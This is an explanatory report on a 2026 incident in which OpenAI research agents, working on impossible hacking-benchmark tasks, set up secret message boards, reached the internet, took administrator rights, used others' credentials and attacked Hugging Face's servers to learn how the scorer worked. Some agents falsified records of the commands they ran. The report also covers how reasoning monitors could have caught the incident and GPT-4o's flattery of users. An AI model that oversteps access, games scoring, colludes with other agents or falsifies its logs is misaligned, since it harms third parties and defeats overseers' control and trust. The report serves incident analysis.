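*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Each transcript contained the agent's actions and written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

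At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

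OpenAI then provided all the transcripts that a simple search linked to the message board. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. They also changed their conclusions, because the larger set showed that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it points out that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript.

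There was too much text for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as overlooking a large part of the data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they found no instance of this.

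OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed the questions with METR, and could remove any non-public information. METR took no payment and reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls.

### Inferring a motive from written reasoning

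Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. METR's later investigation complicates both points.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag (the answer) for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

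To reach this conclusion, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the main motive as learning about the scorer for around 60% of the agents and as finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check the labels in detail and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate.

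OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still identifies looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are closer than they appear, since OpenAI also reports that most agents had the correct flag but carried on because they thought it wasn't enough.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, so it is better evidence when the model's actions agree with it, as they often did here. Many agents kept working for days after they had the flag, which would make little sense if they only needed an answer. Some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", then ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information.

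The transcripts also contain evidence that the agents recognised what they were doing. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar remarks, and one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But such objections rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which sent a warning.

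### How the conditions combined

Both investigations trace the attack to tasks that had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some could run for days. Those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find the message board.

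OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That combination may have been rare, but once it was in place, the failure was common. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This makes it a rare-input failure. The unusual input was a set of messages from other agents, and a model that had read them was likely to misbehave.

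A test of one agent at a time could not have produced those messages. A developer also could not have forecast the attack by multiplying the failure probability of a single run by the number of runs, because the runs were not independent. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. The number of agents running at once therefore affected how likely each was to fail. Perrow thought designers could not list unexpected interactions like this one in advance.

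### Looking for the cause in training

METR's remit did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI investigated that question by using automated monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased over time in training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same overall rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became much more common.

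Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing setup, copied the original and received a high score. Another agent had to get a post on a simulated social media site to show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

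OpenAI thinks the unauthorised message boards arose from training in which models use an official tool to work together. An agent would leave a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present.

This history is plausible but mostly based on trends. Cheating in training rose before the attack, and the attack involved cheating, but that doesn't show how much the earlier rewards contributed. OpenAI writes only that they "may have contributed". To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model without the rewarded shortcuts and another without the collaboration tool, then give both the same impossible tasks.

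After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise other systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. This suggests that the bare research setup made the failure much more likely. But the reduction is only reassuring if the original rate was low, because a model that had failed in one run in ten could still fail in up to one in 1,000.

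### An explanation without internals

Both investigations draw their conclusions from what the agents wrote and did. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

This made sense as containment, but it meant researchers could not repeat a run with one thing changed, which is one of the main advantages of studying a neural network. If the model were available in a secure environment, they could tell an agent that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether it still joins the attack. They could also remove the messages in which other agents applied pressure, such as one that reminded a hesitant agent of its promise to sacrifice its run.

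The agents may have joined the attack because they expected a reward, because other agents told them to, or because training had made cooperation a habit. Their written reasoning gives some support to all three explanations and can't settle the question alone. Changing the agents' activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could test these explanations. Without such tests, the investigators can describe the conditions in which the agents attacked, but not the internal process that led most of them to join and one to refuse.

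### Signs before the attack

By July, similar behaviour had been occurring in OpenAI's research systems for two months. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| 13 May | An agent used exposed credentials belonging to a Hugging Face user to look for the same file | None reported |
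| 26 May | Agents gained internet access through the shared server | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents obtained administrator rights on the server | None reported until July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
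| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the server unavailable | Responders found the unauthorised administrator access, and staff rebuilt the server |

People had therefore seen several of these events as signs that something was wrong. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Staff had identified the board eight days earlier, so either the information didn't reach those leaders or nobody had made its importance clear.

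In July, staff treated the problem as a security fault. They closed the known route to administrator access and removed the shared credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up new message boards. The repair was correct, but it addressed only the weakness the agents had used. An explanation of the agents' behaviour would have been more useful, because anyone who knew that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way out, and would use any shared system to contact each other, could have predicted that they would try again.

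In this sense, the attack on Hugging Face repeated earlier failures. The agents had already communicated secretly, escaped onto the internet and used other people's credentials, so preventing the attack didn't require foreseeing an entirely new kind of failure. The scale and the sustained attack on another company were new.

### How clear the signs were

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI agrees that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who know about the attack will probably find the signs more obvious than they were at the time.

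The table makes them look even clearer because it omits everything else staff had to deal with in those weeks. In a test of hacking ability, a network scan may have looked like part of the task. To judge the 27 June decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

But hindsight can't explain everything, because the responders found in June, before anyone knew the outcome, that agents were using the server as a message board. They correctly identified what was happening but underestimated how serious it was.

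The Decoder reported in July that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically, and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. A log that included alerts that led nowhere would also help with the problem of hindsight, because investigators could compare those alerts with the ones that came before a disaster.

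### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it now uses would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI models to read the agents' reasoning and actions. If the claim is right, OpenAI could have detected the failure before the breach without understanding the model's internals.

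The current system's success on this incident is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. For its review of old runs, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to better detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the current system benefits from the same adjustments, we can infer little from its success about how it would handle a different incident. A fairer test would use incidents its developers had not seen and would also measure how often it flags harmless runs.

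An alert also has to change what people do. On 27 June, a tool raised an alert and staff investigated, but the test continued. In such a case, OpenAI's new rules may matter more than the monitor. When a serious alert comes in, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

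The monitor also depends on models writing down what they are about to do. The agents in July did so openly. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no evidence that they tried to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, so models have had little incentive to learn to disguise it.

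That openness may not last, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely to write down incriminating information. A monitor would then have less to detect, and investigators would find it harder to establish a motive after an incident. They would still have the agents' actions and any messages the agents had to make understandable to each other. METR could probably have worked out from those alone that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, but it would have had much less evidence that they knew the attack was out of bounds.

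### The update that felt slightly off

The excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a very different failure, mild in most conversations and common enough for users to notice within days. But the model also behaved dangerously by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. A model that agrees with users more in general would also be more likely to agree in the worst cases, such as when someone is in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

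OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The model generally did well on the standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

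Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI chose the positive results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users had a weakness because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge such trials and had also started to use them as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty could therefore do well in the trial because of that fault, which the trial should have exposed.

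OpenAI's provisional explanation concerned the model's training, not its internals. Several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The user ratings probably made this worse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a release even if testers' impressions were the only evidence.

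OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine, so it may have been a weaker warning than it looks in hindsight. If they had doubts about nearly every update, blocking releases because of those doubts would stop nearly all of them. Investigating a vague doubt is more practical. The testers could have spent another day or two working out what felt wrong, and a simple comparison of the old and new models' answers to users with bad plans might have shown them.

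In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. A developer can make that decision from an example of a failure or a rough idea of its rate, without knowing the mechanism. But if a model is shelved, nobody learns what it would have done in public. Published investigations mostly cover warnings that people didn't act on, so we can't tell from them how many of the warnings that stopped a release were false alarms.
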